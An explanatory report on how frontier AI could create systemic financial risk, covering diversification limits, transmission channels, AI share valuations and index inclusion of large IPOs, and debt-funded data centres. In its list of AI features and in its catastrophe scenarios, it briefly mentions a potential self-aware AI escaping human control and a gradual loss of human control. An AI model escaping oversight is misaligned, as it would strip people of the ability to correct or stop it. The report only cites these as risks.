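# Frontier AI as a Systemic Risk to Financial Institutions and Investment Portfolios

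## How trouble in AI could become trouble in finance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Financial institutions invest in the companies that make these models, lend to people and firms whose incomes the models may change, and increasingly use the models in their own work. Each of these ties can cause losses, most of which are ordinary business risk. This section covers only losses that spread and hurt people who had no dealings with the AI company, borrower or bank where the trouble began.

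Economists call that possibility systemic risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch over the financial system as a whole, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy" of the Union or a member state, and for the working of the single market. The real economy is everything outside finance, including production, jobs and household spending. Under this definition, even a large fall in share prices is not systemic unless it threatens serious harm to the real economy. The definition also allows that any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree, so it covers pension funds, insurers and payment systems as well as banks.

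### Losses that diversification cannot remove

An asset owner is an institution that invests for beneficiaries or on its own account, such as a pension fund, sovereign fund, endowment or insurer. It usually protects itself against loss by holding many different assets.

Suppose a pension fund holds equal stakes in 200 companies. One of them sells translation software, a new AI model does the same job for almost nothing, and the company's shares become worthless. The fund loses 0.5% but probably gets some of that back, because it also owns companies that now pay less for translation. With 2,000 holdings, the loss would be 0.05%. Now suppose an attack shuts down a country's payment system for long enough to cause a recession, and all 200 companies lose a fifth of their value. The fund loses 20%, and it would lose the same with 2,000 holdings. This is undiversifiable risk, the risk that remains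 however many assets an investor holds.

A standard formula shows where the limit lies. Let every holding have the same volatility σ (the standard deviation of its yearly return) and every pair of holdings the same correlation ρ. The variance of an equal-weighted portfolio of n holdings is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the second approaches ρσ². If each holding has a volatility of 30% and the correlation between holdings is 0.25, ten holdings bring the portfolio's volatility down to about 17%, but adding more can't bring it below 15%. If the correlation rises to 0.5, that minimum rises to 21%. AI can therefore make a portfolio riskier without making any single company riskier, if many companies or many investors come to depend on the same thing.

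The problem is most severe for a universal owner, an asset owner so large and diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy. Selling its stake in a company does not remove its exposure to the economy, so some universal owners try to reduce the risk itself.

### From shock to recession

A transmission channel is the chain of steps by which a shock in one place causes losses in another. Each channel from AI to finance has four links. The first is the shock. The second is the exposure, which means that somebody holds an asset, has made a loan or relies on a service that the shock hits. The third is the amplifier, in which the people and firms who lose money act in ways that cause losses for others. A familiar example is a fund that has borrowed to invest and must now sell. The fourth is the damage, when lenders stop lending or payments stop moving, and firms and households outside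 finance cut back.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, sorts the sources of systemic risk into five categories, which fit the middle of this chain well. Two of them describe who is affected. Common exposure means that many institutions face the same risk factor, such as a wave of mortgage defaults. Lack of substitutability means that very few suppliers provide a critical service. The report's example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that brought down millions of Windows machines in July 2024 (the report dates it a year later).

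Liquidity mismatch and leverage amplify shocks. A bank has a liquidity mismatch when it owes depositors cash on demand but holds loans it cannot sell quickly. Once depositors have reason to worry about the bank's health, they run. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, makes booms and busts self-reinforcing, since rising prices make it easier to borrow and falling prices force borrowers to sell. Interconnectedness, the web of claims between institutions, creates exposures and also amplifies shocks by passing losses from one institution to another.

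Most of these were at work at the insurer AIG in 2008. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, AIG had become tied to much of the financial system, but even its own counterparties could not see most of the exposures. When it got into difficulty, they hurried to close their positions. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, by contrast, fast automated trading drove a sudden fall in the market for US share-index futures, but the damage was limited. In flash crashes so far, prices have soon recovered and few institutions have suffered. A violent market move can therefore end without serious harm to the financial system, and anyone who claims that AI poses a systemic risk has to explain why the harm would spread that far.

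### Five shocks

AI may disappoint investors. The European Central Bank warned in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms. Those firms are also taking on more debt, and circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. If investors lower their earnings expectations, they could set off an AI correction, meaning a large, lasting fall in the prices of AI-related assets.

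AI could also cause financial trouble by succeeding, if it displaces workers who owe banks and investors money. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity and unemployment rise together, middle-class incomes fall, households spend less, and the tax base and housing markets weaken at a time when the cost of public debt leaves governments little room to respond. The estimates it cites vary widely. One is a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Another is a loss to AI of up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years, with unemployment of 10–20%.

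Attackers may use AI against the financial system. In July 2026 the ESRB called frontier models "a paradigm shift for cybersecurity", as PYMNTS reported in *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The board expects the models to strengthen defences eventually, but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. The Bank of England made a similar argument the same day.

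The AI that financial firms run themselves may also fail in many of them at once. Banks and asset managers use it for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports European Central Bank research from November 2026, which found that AI could expose these firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

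Lastly, AI may cause a catastrophe. The World Economic Forum describes automated military systems that escalate a crisis in seconds, small groups that use AI to design biological weapons, and a gradual loss of human control. In these cases the damage would start in the real economy, and the financial system would then fail because the people, firms and governments behind its assets could no longer pay.

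The first two shocks happen under opposite conditions, which makes it hard to hedge against both. An insurer that holds a lot of mortgages and worries that AI will put its borrowers out of work might hedge by buying shares in AI companies, which should gain if AI takes over a great deal of paid work. If AI disappoints instead, the borrowers keep their jobs, but the insurer loses money on the shares it bought. A fund that sells its AI shares for fear of a correction has the reverse problem. If AI succeeds, the fund loses money on its loans and has no gains from AI shares to offset the losses.

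AI could displace workers while competition between developers passes most of the benefit to their customers. Borrowers would then lose their incomes and shareholders would lose money too. An investor who hedges with AI shares is therefore betting on who captures the profits as well as on whether the technology works. The two shocks could also come one after the other, with a market correction early in a decade and job displacement late in it.

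### Features of AI that could add to systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues give the most systematic list of what could transmit a shock from AI to finance. They identify eleven existing features of AI that could create or amplify systemic risk.

| Feature of AI | How it could add to systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Users and supervisors cannot follow what complex systems do, so some exposures come to light only in a crisis |
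| Concentration and entry barriers | A few providers become hubs, and customers cannot switch cheaply when one fails |
| Model uniformity | Firms that rely on the same few models take similar positions and react alike to news |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Good results in calm times encourage risk taking; one visible error can destroy the trust |
| Speed | Markets react faster than anyone can stop them |
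| Opacity and concealment | Users can hide what they are doing from managers, customers and authorities |
| Malicious uses | Criminals and hostile states reach more victims with better tools |
| Hallucinations and misinformation | Many investors act on the same false output, then rush to reverse |
| Dependence on past data | Models misjudge rare events, and misjudge them in the same way |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling could disable a provider on which many firms rely |
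| Inscrutability | A surprise in a model's behaviour sets off a run on positions that investors took on its advice |

They add two potential features: complete human reliance on AI and a self-aware AI that escapes human control. They then mark which of the five sources of systemic risk they see as linked to each feature. Monitoring challenges are linked to all five sources. Concentration and model uniformity are linked to four each, while untested legal status and inscrutability are linked to only one.

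The list seems to be ordered by number of links, but the paper says it does not measure their intensity. A feature with two links could do more damage than one with four. For example, malicious use comes seventh in the list and is not among the five features singled out in a shorter policy note by Cecchetti and colleagues, yet cyber attack is the danger the ESRB chose to warn about in July 2026. The grid is expert reasoning about what could connect to what, and the paper calls the list speculative and incomplete.

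Cecchetti and colleagues also cover the five shocks unevenly. They concentrate on how AI changes the supply of financial services, so they are most useful on attacks and on common failures inside finance. They discuss the labour market more briefly and mention the high valuations of AI companies only in a footnote.

They trace the risks to how firms and societies choose to deploy AI, and think regulators could handle most of them without new tools, by recalibrating existing ones such as capital requirements, liquidity requirements and circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a sharp move). But regulators designed much of this toolkit to restrict banks' balance sheets, and the main AI developers are not financial institutions, so financial supervisors have no direct authority over them.

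### What a survey of concern can tell an investor

Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed people from business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society about 33 global risks. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, of which 1,105 rated severity. These respondents estimated each risk's likely impact over the next two years and the next ten on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by their simple average scores. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

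That rise is between two time horizons in the same survey, so it does not mean that concern jumped during 2025. On the ten-year list, AI ranked only one place higher than the year before.

The ranking also doesn't show how probable an AI disaster is. The Forum asked how severe the impact would be, and a respondent who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely but terrible might still answer 7. A separate question asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and 4% picked AI, which put it eighth. That 4% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent had given AI a 10% chance of causing a crisis and war a 20% chance, AI would have received no votes. The category is also too broad to check afterwards, since the World Economic Forum defines it as any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses,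 ecosystems or economies. The respondents come from the Forum's own network, with 38% from business and 37% from Europe, rather than from a panel of forecasters with a known record.

The survey's categories also scatter the AI risks that matter to a financial reader. A crash in AI shares would fall under "asset bubble burst", which ranks 18th over two years and 27th over ten. An AI-assisted attack on a bank would fall under "cyber insecurity", which ranks 6th over two years, and mass displacement of workers would fall under unemployment, which ranks 13th over two years and 14th over ten. Much of the concern about AI and finance may therefore sit outside the AI entry, and the Forum suggests that respondents may see AI risks as part of other, more current ones. The survey is decent evidence that influential people expect harm from AI to grow over the decade, but a pension fund cannot use it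 to work out how much to set aside.

### Three grades of evidence

The evidence is stronger for some links in the chain than for others, and it comes in three grades. The strongest is an observed event, such as the CrowdStrike outage, which showed that one supplier's mistake can stop machines all over the world. AI did not cause the outage, so it is evidence of the exposure but not of how likely an AI shock is.

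The next kind of evidence comes from models and experiments, in which researchers choose the assumptions or control the conditions. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, who found that people relied too heavily on advice when they knew it came from an AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. Overreliance is therefore a real tendency, though professional traders with money at stake may not show it to the same degree.

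Scenarios are the weakest grade of evidence. A scenario is a coherent account of what could happen, such as the Forum's picture of rising productivity alongside mass unemployment. It can reveal an exposure that nobody had noticed, but its vividness doesn't indicate how likely it is.

Each link in the chain has its own grade. An asset owner can count its AI shares today, and a researcher can model what happens when indebted funds sell theirs, but the size of the initial fall is still a guess. As of December 2026, no AI shock had passed through every link and caused a recession, so every estimate of the final damage relies on a model or a scenario for at least one link.

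## A fall in AI share prices

Shares in AI companies can lose half their value even while the companies keep growing and improving their models, if investors conclude that profits will grow more slowly than they had assumed. The fall is larger when more of the share price was based on profits expected many years away.

### Why small disappointments move prices so far

A share is worth the cash it will pay its owner, with later payments counting for less. Suppose a company will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return r to hold the share. Its value today is

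P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

If r is greater than g, this sum comes to

P = D/(r − g).

Economists call this the Gordon growth model. The price depends on the gap between r and g, and if the gap is only two percentage points, a one-point change in either rate widens or narrows it by half. With a dividend of 1, the prices are as follows.

| Required return r | Growth g | Price | Change |
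|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 50 | |
| 7.5% | 5% | 40 | −20% |
| 7% | 4% | 33 | −33% |
| 7.5% | 4% | 29 | −43% |

Next year's dividend is the same in every row. A slow-growing company's price is much less sensitive to the growth forecast. If investors require a 7% return from a water utility and expect 1% growth, its price is 16.7 times next year's dividend. Cutting the growth forecast to zero lowers the price to 14.3 times that dividend, a loss of 14%. The first ten dividends account for 44% of the utility's value at 1% growth. At 5% growth, they account for only 17%, and the rest comes from later dividends.

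The formula is crude, because young AI companies pay no dividends and no company can outgrow the economy for ever. Analysts therefore usually assume a period of fast growth followed by a slower rate, but the valuation is still sensitive to the growth assumed. If investors expect a company's profits to grow by 20% a year for ten years and they grow by 15% instead, profits at the end will be about 35% lower than expected.

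In late 2026, there was upward pressure on r and a risk that g would fall. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned that disappointing news about the rate and form of AI adoption could cause an "abrupt repricing" in markets, according to eNCA's *ECB warns of market risks if AI boom stalls* (2026). Higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, major central banks were raising interest rates, and long-term bond yields had risen considerably. Some policymakers at the US Federal Reserve suggested a half-point rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). A half-point rise in the overnight rate would push r up, though not by a full half point, because r reflects interest rates over decades plus a premium for risk. A higher r would lower the value of shares priced at 50 times next year's dividend.

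### What an index fund already owns

Many asset owners hold shares through index funds, which copy a published list of companies. Most large indices weight each company by its market value, so the proportions of the fund change with share prices. Suppose AI companies make up 20% of an index, and their shares double while all others stay flat. AI companies then make up 33% of both the index and the fund, even though the fund has not traded and its trustees have not discussed AI.

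Something like this has happened to the S&P 500, the main US index. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of it, more than at any time in the previous 50 years. All five were technology companies with large stakes in AI. In the same month JPMorgan's economists put the share of 30 AI-linked companies at 44%. Any figure of this kind depends on which companies count as AI-related, and some cases, such as Apple, are arguable.

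Global indices provide less diversification from US AI shares than their name suggests. US companies made up roughly 70% of the MSCI World index of developed markets at the end of 2025. If 44% of the US portion was AI-linked, it accounted for about 30% of the world index, before counting foreign suppliers such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Investors outside the United States therefore hold much of the same risk. An ECB analysis from November 2024 found that euro area investors were more exposed to the effects of passive investing through their large holdings of US shares than through their own market.

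To see what this means for a portfolio, take an index in which AI companies have a weight of 35%. Let their shares fall by 60% and all others by 15%, as investors become more cautious and AI companies cancel orders. The loss is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 15% = 21% + 9.75% ≈ 31%.

AI shares cause about two-thirds of the loss, and the index must rise by 44% to recover. If AI shares had made up 20% of the index, it would have lost 24% from the same falls in share prices. These falls are illustrative, not a forecast. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has run its own stress test of an AI correction.

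A fund that keeps half its money in bonds would lose about 15%, provided the bonds hold their value. They might not if a rise in interest rates set off the fall in share prices.

### How a new giant enters the index

Until 2026, some of the most valuable AI developers were owned mostly by private investors, and an ordinary pension fund had little direct exposure to them. Very large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, have begun to change that. The ECB's November 2026 review includes a special feature by Scommegna (2026), *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*. According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the review said that a wave of large IPOs could be a sign of excessive optimism late in a market cycle, that technology companies are also rapidly taking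 on debt, and that markets are exposed to an abrupt sell-off. One reason to see IPOs as such a sign is that owners choose when to sell and prefer to do so when prices are high.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, floated on 19 November 2026, in a month when markets also sold off. It offered 980 million shares at $83 and raised about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. The shares opened at $111.50, according to *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026), and closed 17% above the offer price. That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below $83. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune.

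With the number of shares unchanged, Anthropic's value therefore rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in less than two weeks. In the formula, starting from r = 7% and g = 5%, a 45% price rise requires g to increase by only about 0.6 of a percentage point, and nobody can forecast an AI company's growth that precisely. The small supply of shares probably made the swings larger, since the sale covered only about 5% of the company.

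Index funds have to buy such a company once the index provider admits it, and providers differ in how long they wait. Nasdaq changed its rules to admit very large new companies sooner. Von Rotberg's *J. Safra Sarasin: le mega Ipo comportano dei rischi*, a June 2026 note from the Swiss bank, reports that Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be open to public trading, from 1 May. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, was then preparing to sell less than 4% of its shares and would not have met the old requirement. S&P Dow Jones Indices considered admitting companies sooner but kept its one-year rule, as Europe Sun's *S&P keeps one-year rule for IPO inclusion in stock indexes* reported in June. Funds that track the S&P 500 therefore do not have to buy Anthropic until November 2027 at the earliest.

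The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, is due to add Anthropic on 21 December. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Faisal cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these funds will have to buy $4.6 billion of Anthropic shares, Inquisitr gives about $6 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion. These amounts imply that Anthropic will make up about 0.6% to 1.5% of the funds' $800 billion in assets.

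That is small for someone who owns such a fund, but it matters more to the market in Anthropic's shares. At about $120 a share, $6 billion buys 50 million shares, or 5% of all those sold in the flotation, and $12 billion buys 10%. The index funds buy whether or not the price is fair, and other traders know roughly when they will do so. Two days before the shares began trading, Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) listed 11 December for the Russell 1000, a broad US index, and 21 December for the Nasdaq-100. Traders can buy ahead of those dates and sell to the index funds at a higher price.

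Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, thinks the concern is overdone. Its article *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) points out that many broad indices count only the shares the public can trade. Vanguard expected these to be 5–7% of Anthropic's total, so the initial effect on a diversified portfolio may be modest. The arithmetic is right, though Vanguard has an interest in defending index funds.

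It is also temporary. Lock-up agreements usually prevent founders, employees and early investors from selling for some months after a flotation. As they sell, the tradable share of the company grows, which raises its weight in the index and requires index funds to buy more. If the tradable share rose from 5% to 50% at an unchanged price, a weight based on tradable shares would rise about tenfold. Index funds would then be buying from the people who know the company best. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, link the collapse of internet shares in 2000 partly to expiring lock-ups, which allowed a large group of insiders to sell.

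Passive buying matters mainly because it spreads AI shares among savers who never chose them. It does not follow that index funds would start a crash. A fund that tracks an index does not sell a company's shares because their price has fallen, and it has to sell only when investors withdraw money.

### The case that earnings justify the prices

High AI share prices are justified if the companies earn the profits investors expect. The largest AI-related companies are already among the most profitable in history. Microsoft earned about $102 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025. These companies also had large businesses before the AI boom, which they would still have after a correction.

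Official warnings have a poor record as signals to sell. The Irish Times' *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* (2026) appeared in a month when many US shares were heading for record highs. The ECB had used the word "bubble" about AI shares as early as November 2024 (China Daily, 2024), and a pension fund that sold on that warning would have missed a large gain. Warnings can be reasonable and still useless for timing, because the formula shows how far prices would fall if expectations changed but not when they will change.

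AI developers' revenue is more direct evidence, because it shows what customers will pay. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received.

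More recent reports are less encouraging. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months are weak evidence about growth over a decade, and the timing of contracts or new models could explain them. But when a company's price assumes years of fast growth, a pause can lead investors to lower g.

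Even the revenue of AI companies is hard to establish. In September many outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), explained that someone had adjusted this figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does for its own revenue. This change in method alone raises the figure by 40%. Investors comparing the two companies' published revenue should first check that both count it in the same way.

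A rough calculation shows how successful AI companies must be to justify their share prices. Suppose investors want 9% a year from a company worth $1.75 trillion, and it pays them nothing for ten years while it invests. It must be worth $4.1 trillion by then. If its profits grow by 5% a year from then on, it must pay out about $166 billion in the eleventh year to justify that value, well above what Microsoft or Alphabet earned in 2025. That is possible if AI takes over a large part of paid work, but only if competition still leaves the company a wide profit margin.

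Suppliers' profits also support their share prices less than they seem to. Chip makers and hyperscalers (very large technology companies that build and rent out data centres) sell computing power to AI developers, who pay for part of it with investors' money. If investors stopped funding the developers, the suppliers' profits would fall too, so a supplier's shares can look cheap relative to this year's earnings just before those earnings shrink.

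The revenue shows that demand for frontier models is real and has grown extremely fast, but it does not yet show that selling them is profitable. Investors have priced AI shares on the assumption that it will be very profitable.

### How a fall would reach people who own no shares

When share prices fall, shareholders feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Shops, restaurants and builders then lose income, including those whose staff own no shares.

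Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, measured the effect of share wealth on spending by comparing US counties where residents own a lot of shares with counties where they own few. When the market rose, employment and pay at businesses that serve local customers rose more in the counties with more shares. From this they inferred that an extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by about 3.2 cents a year. Comparing counties helps separate the effect of wealth from that of good economic news, which raises share prices and spending everywhere at once.

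Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the one in 2000 would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, about 70% of a year's GDP, and cost foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that the loss to American households would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two, before counting any fall in investment. The county study implies a similar fall in consumption. At 3.2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $640 billion, or about 3% of US consumer spending in 2024.

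The same effect has supported the economy while AI share prices have been rising, and a correction would remove that support. JPMorgan's economists estimated in October 2025 that gains in the shares of 30 companies they classed as AI-linked had added more than $5 trillion to household wealth within a year and about $180 billion to annual spending, 0.9% of the total.

These estimates could be too high. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and rich people can absorb a loss without changing how they live. The effect also builds over a year or two, which gives governments and central banks time to respond.

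### What happened after the dot-com boom

The closest precedent is the boom in internet and telecoms shares that ended in March 2000. The Nasdaq Composite index fell by 78% over the next two and a half years, and the S&P 500 by about half.

Many investors lost most of their money even though the internet became as important as its supporters believed. Cisco, for example, made equipment that carried internet traffic. Its yearly revenue tripled from $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Its profits in 2000 had looked solid, but many of its customers were young telecoms companies spending investors' money. When investors stopped funding them, Cisco went from a profit of $2.7 billion to a loss of $1 billion in one year.

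Today's leading companies are larger and more profitable than those of 2000, and fewer tiny companies without revenue have come to market. According to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks flotations, 476 companies floated in the United States in 1999, and their shares rose by 71% on average on the first day, compared with 17% for Anthropic. The Bank of England's committee found in October 2025 that US shares were almost as expensive as at the dot-com peak relative to the past ten years of earnings, but less so relative to forecast earnings. The second measure is reassuring only if the forecasts are reliable, and a correction would lead investors to revise them.

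In some respects the position is worse than in the dot-com crash. AI-related companies make up more of the index than their predecessors did, and households and foreigners have more money in US shares. Central banks also have less freedom to help by cutting interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but in late 2026 the major central banks were raising rates because of inflation.

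Those cuts partly explain why the recession of 2001 was short and mild. Companies slashed investment, but consumer spending kept growing, helped by cheap borrowing, tax rebates and rising house prices. The wealth effect of falling share prices presumably still held spending back, but other forces outweighed it.

Banks suffered little damage in the dot-com crash. Only 18 insured US banks failed from 2001 to 2003, compared with 140 in 2009 alone. The main reason is that most of the losses fell on shareholders who had invested their own money, so they did not default on anyone. Telecoms companies had large debts, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the biggest in US history at the time, but bond investors held much of that debt and banks had spread their loans widely. In 2008, by contrast, the losses were on mortgages that banks and other heavily indebted institutions had financed with short-term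 borrowing.

Asset owners fared worse than banks. Several European life insurers had to sell shares as the market fell in 2002 to meet solvency rules, which pushed prices down further. Many company pension schemes went from surplus to deficit.

For banks, the size of a fall in share prices matters less than the amount of debt behind the shares. The ECB judges that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI-related assets, but warns that they could still suffer through their strong links with non-bank financial firms such as hedge funds, insurers and investment funds. AI companies have also begun to borrow on a large scale, so lenders would share the kind of losses that fell mostly on shareholders in 2000.

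## The debt that pays for data centres

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for data centres mostly with cash from advertising, software and cloud services, but their plans have outgrown that cash. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), puts 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 total for the same four companies at roughly $410 billion. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, say these companies increasingly borrow because their investment needs are now so vast.

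Losses can spread further when data centres are funded by debt rather than equity. Shareholders bore most of the losses in the dot-com crash, but an insurer or an indebted fund that loses money on its loans still has to pay its own policyholders and lenders.

### How the money reaches the chips

After cash, a hyperscaler's cheapest way to fund a data centre is usually a bond in its own name. Rating agencies call a bond investment-grade if they think default is unlikely, and most hyperscalers are rated well above that threshold. Alphabet announced a €6 billion bond sale on 2 November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). The whole company is liable for such a bond, so if one data centre fails, Alphabet still owes the money and can repay it from advertising revenue.

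Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds, outside banks and public bond markets. Borrowers usually pay more for it than for a bond, but they can negotiate terms with a few lenders and disclose little. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Outside investors would supply $1.5 trillion of that, including $800 billion from private credit.

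Much of this private money goes through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own a project and borrow against it. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual steps. Several investors put equity into the vehicle, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle borrows from private lenders and builds or buys the data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or a contract to buy computing capacity, and the vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent. The hyperscaler therefore pays rent for years instead of making one large purchase, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing".

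Meta built its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The project's bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it committed to lease the site for only four years at first, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation, so if Meta leaves early and the site has lost value, it must pay the venture, up to a cap.

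At about the same time, Meta sold its own 40-year bonds at a yield nearly a percentage point lower. On $27 billion, that difference comes to more than $200 million a year. Meta in effect pays this for the right to leave and for keeping the debt off its books.

### The promises behind the loans

Lenders finance a vehicle with few assets of its own because a stronger company has promised to pay. The promise is often a lease, but it may also be a take-or-pay contract, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of computing power whether or not it uses it. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a similar promise to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. Under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell.

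A residual value guarantee protects a lender that holds chips as collateral. The guarantor promises that the chips will be worth at least a set amount on a set date and pays any shortfall. Makers of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) give these guarantees to help AI developers buy their products, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But used chips lose value fastest when demand for AI computing is weak, so a chip maker would have to pay out on its guarantees when it was also earning less from new chips.

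Under US accounting rules, a company does not put a lease on its balance sheet until it starts using the asset. Commitments to buy computing power can stay off the balance sheet for longer. In a box in its November 2026 review, the ECB called such commitments "debt-like in economic terms", as Lichtenberg reports. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt behind the AI build-out to appear gradually on hyperscalers' balance sheets, raising their leverage and lowering their credit ratings.

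Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books. The comparison is fair on the accounting, but Citigroup's vehicles held long-term assets and borrowed for weeks or months at a time, so their lenders could stop renewing the loans. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and bondholders can't ask for their money back early, so trouble at a vehicle like this would develop over quarters or years. But construction loans and bank credit lines are shorter, and a project that has to replace them in a bad market could fail quickly.

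### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer, who spends some or all of the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Nvidia's investment helps Anthropic pay Microsoft for computing, Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia records those chip sales as revenue.

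The size of Anthropic's order doesn't show how much computing it would have bought without its suppliers' investment. If the suppliers invest the full $15 billion and Anthropic spends all of it under the contract, half of the $30 billion is their own money coming back. But Anthropic could probably have raised the same amount elsewhere, since public investors paid about $81 billion for its shares a year later. If so, the order reflects real demand. For a weaker developer with no other source of funds, the supplier's money may account for the whole order.

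According to Lichtenberg, the ECB is concerned that these deals inflate the expected revenues of both the chip maker and the cloud provider. The deals also affect reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and book gains when its value rises, even though those gains don't come from sales to customers.

Suppliers have long financed their customers, as carmakers do, but this goes wrong when many customers depend on the same boom. The telecoms equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000, and many of them failed soon afterwards. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that companies often disclose the terms of today's deals poorly and may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each expect to seize the same chips, together they will recover much less than they expect.

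### What the trillion-dollar totals count

In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all issuance by investment-grade companies. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The US Federal Reserve had published its own estimates two weeks earlier, which Lichtenberg describes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of future spending. These totals are similar in size but measure different things.

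| Amount | Who counted | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | Bank of England | Bonds that hyperscalers issue for AI during 2026 |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | Debt that companies of all kinds issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October |
| Up to $740 billion | Fortune | 2026 capital budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
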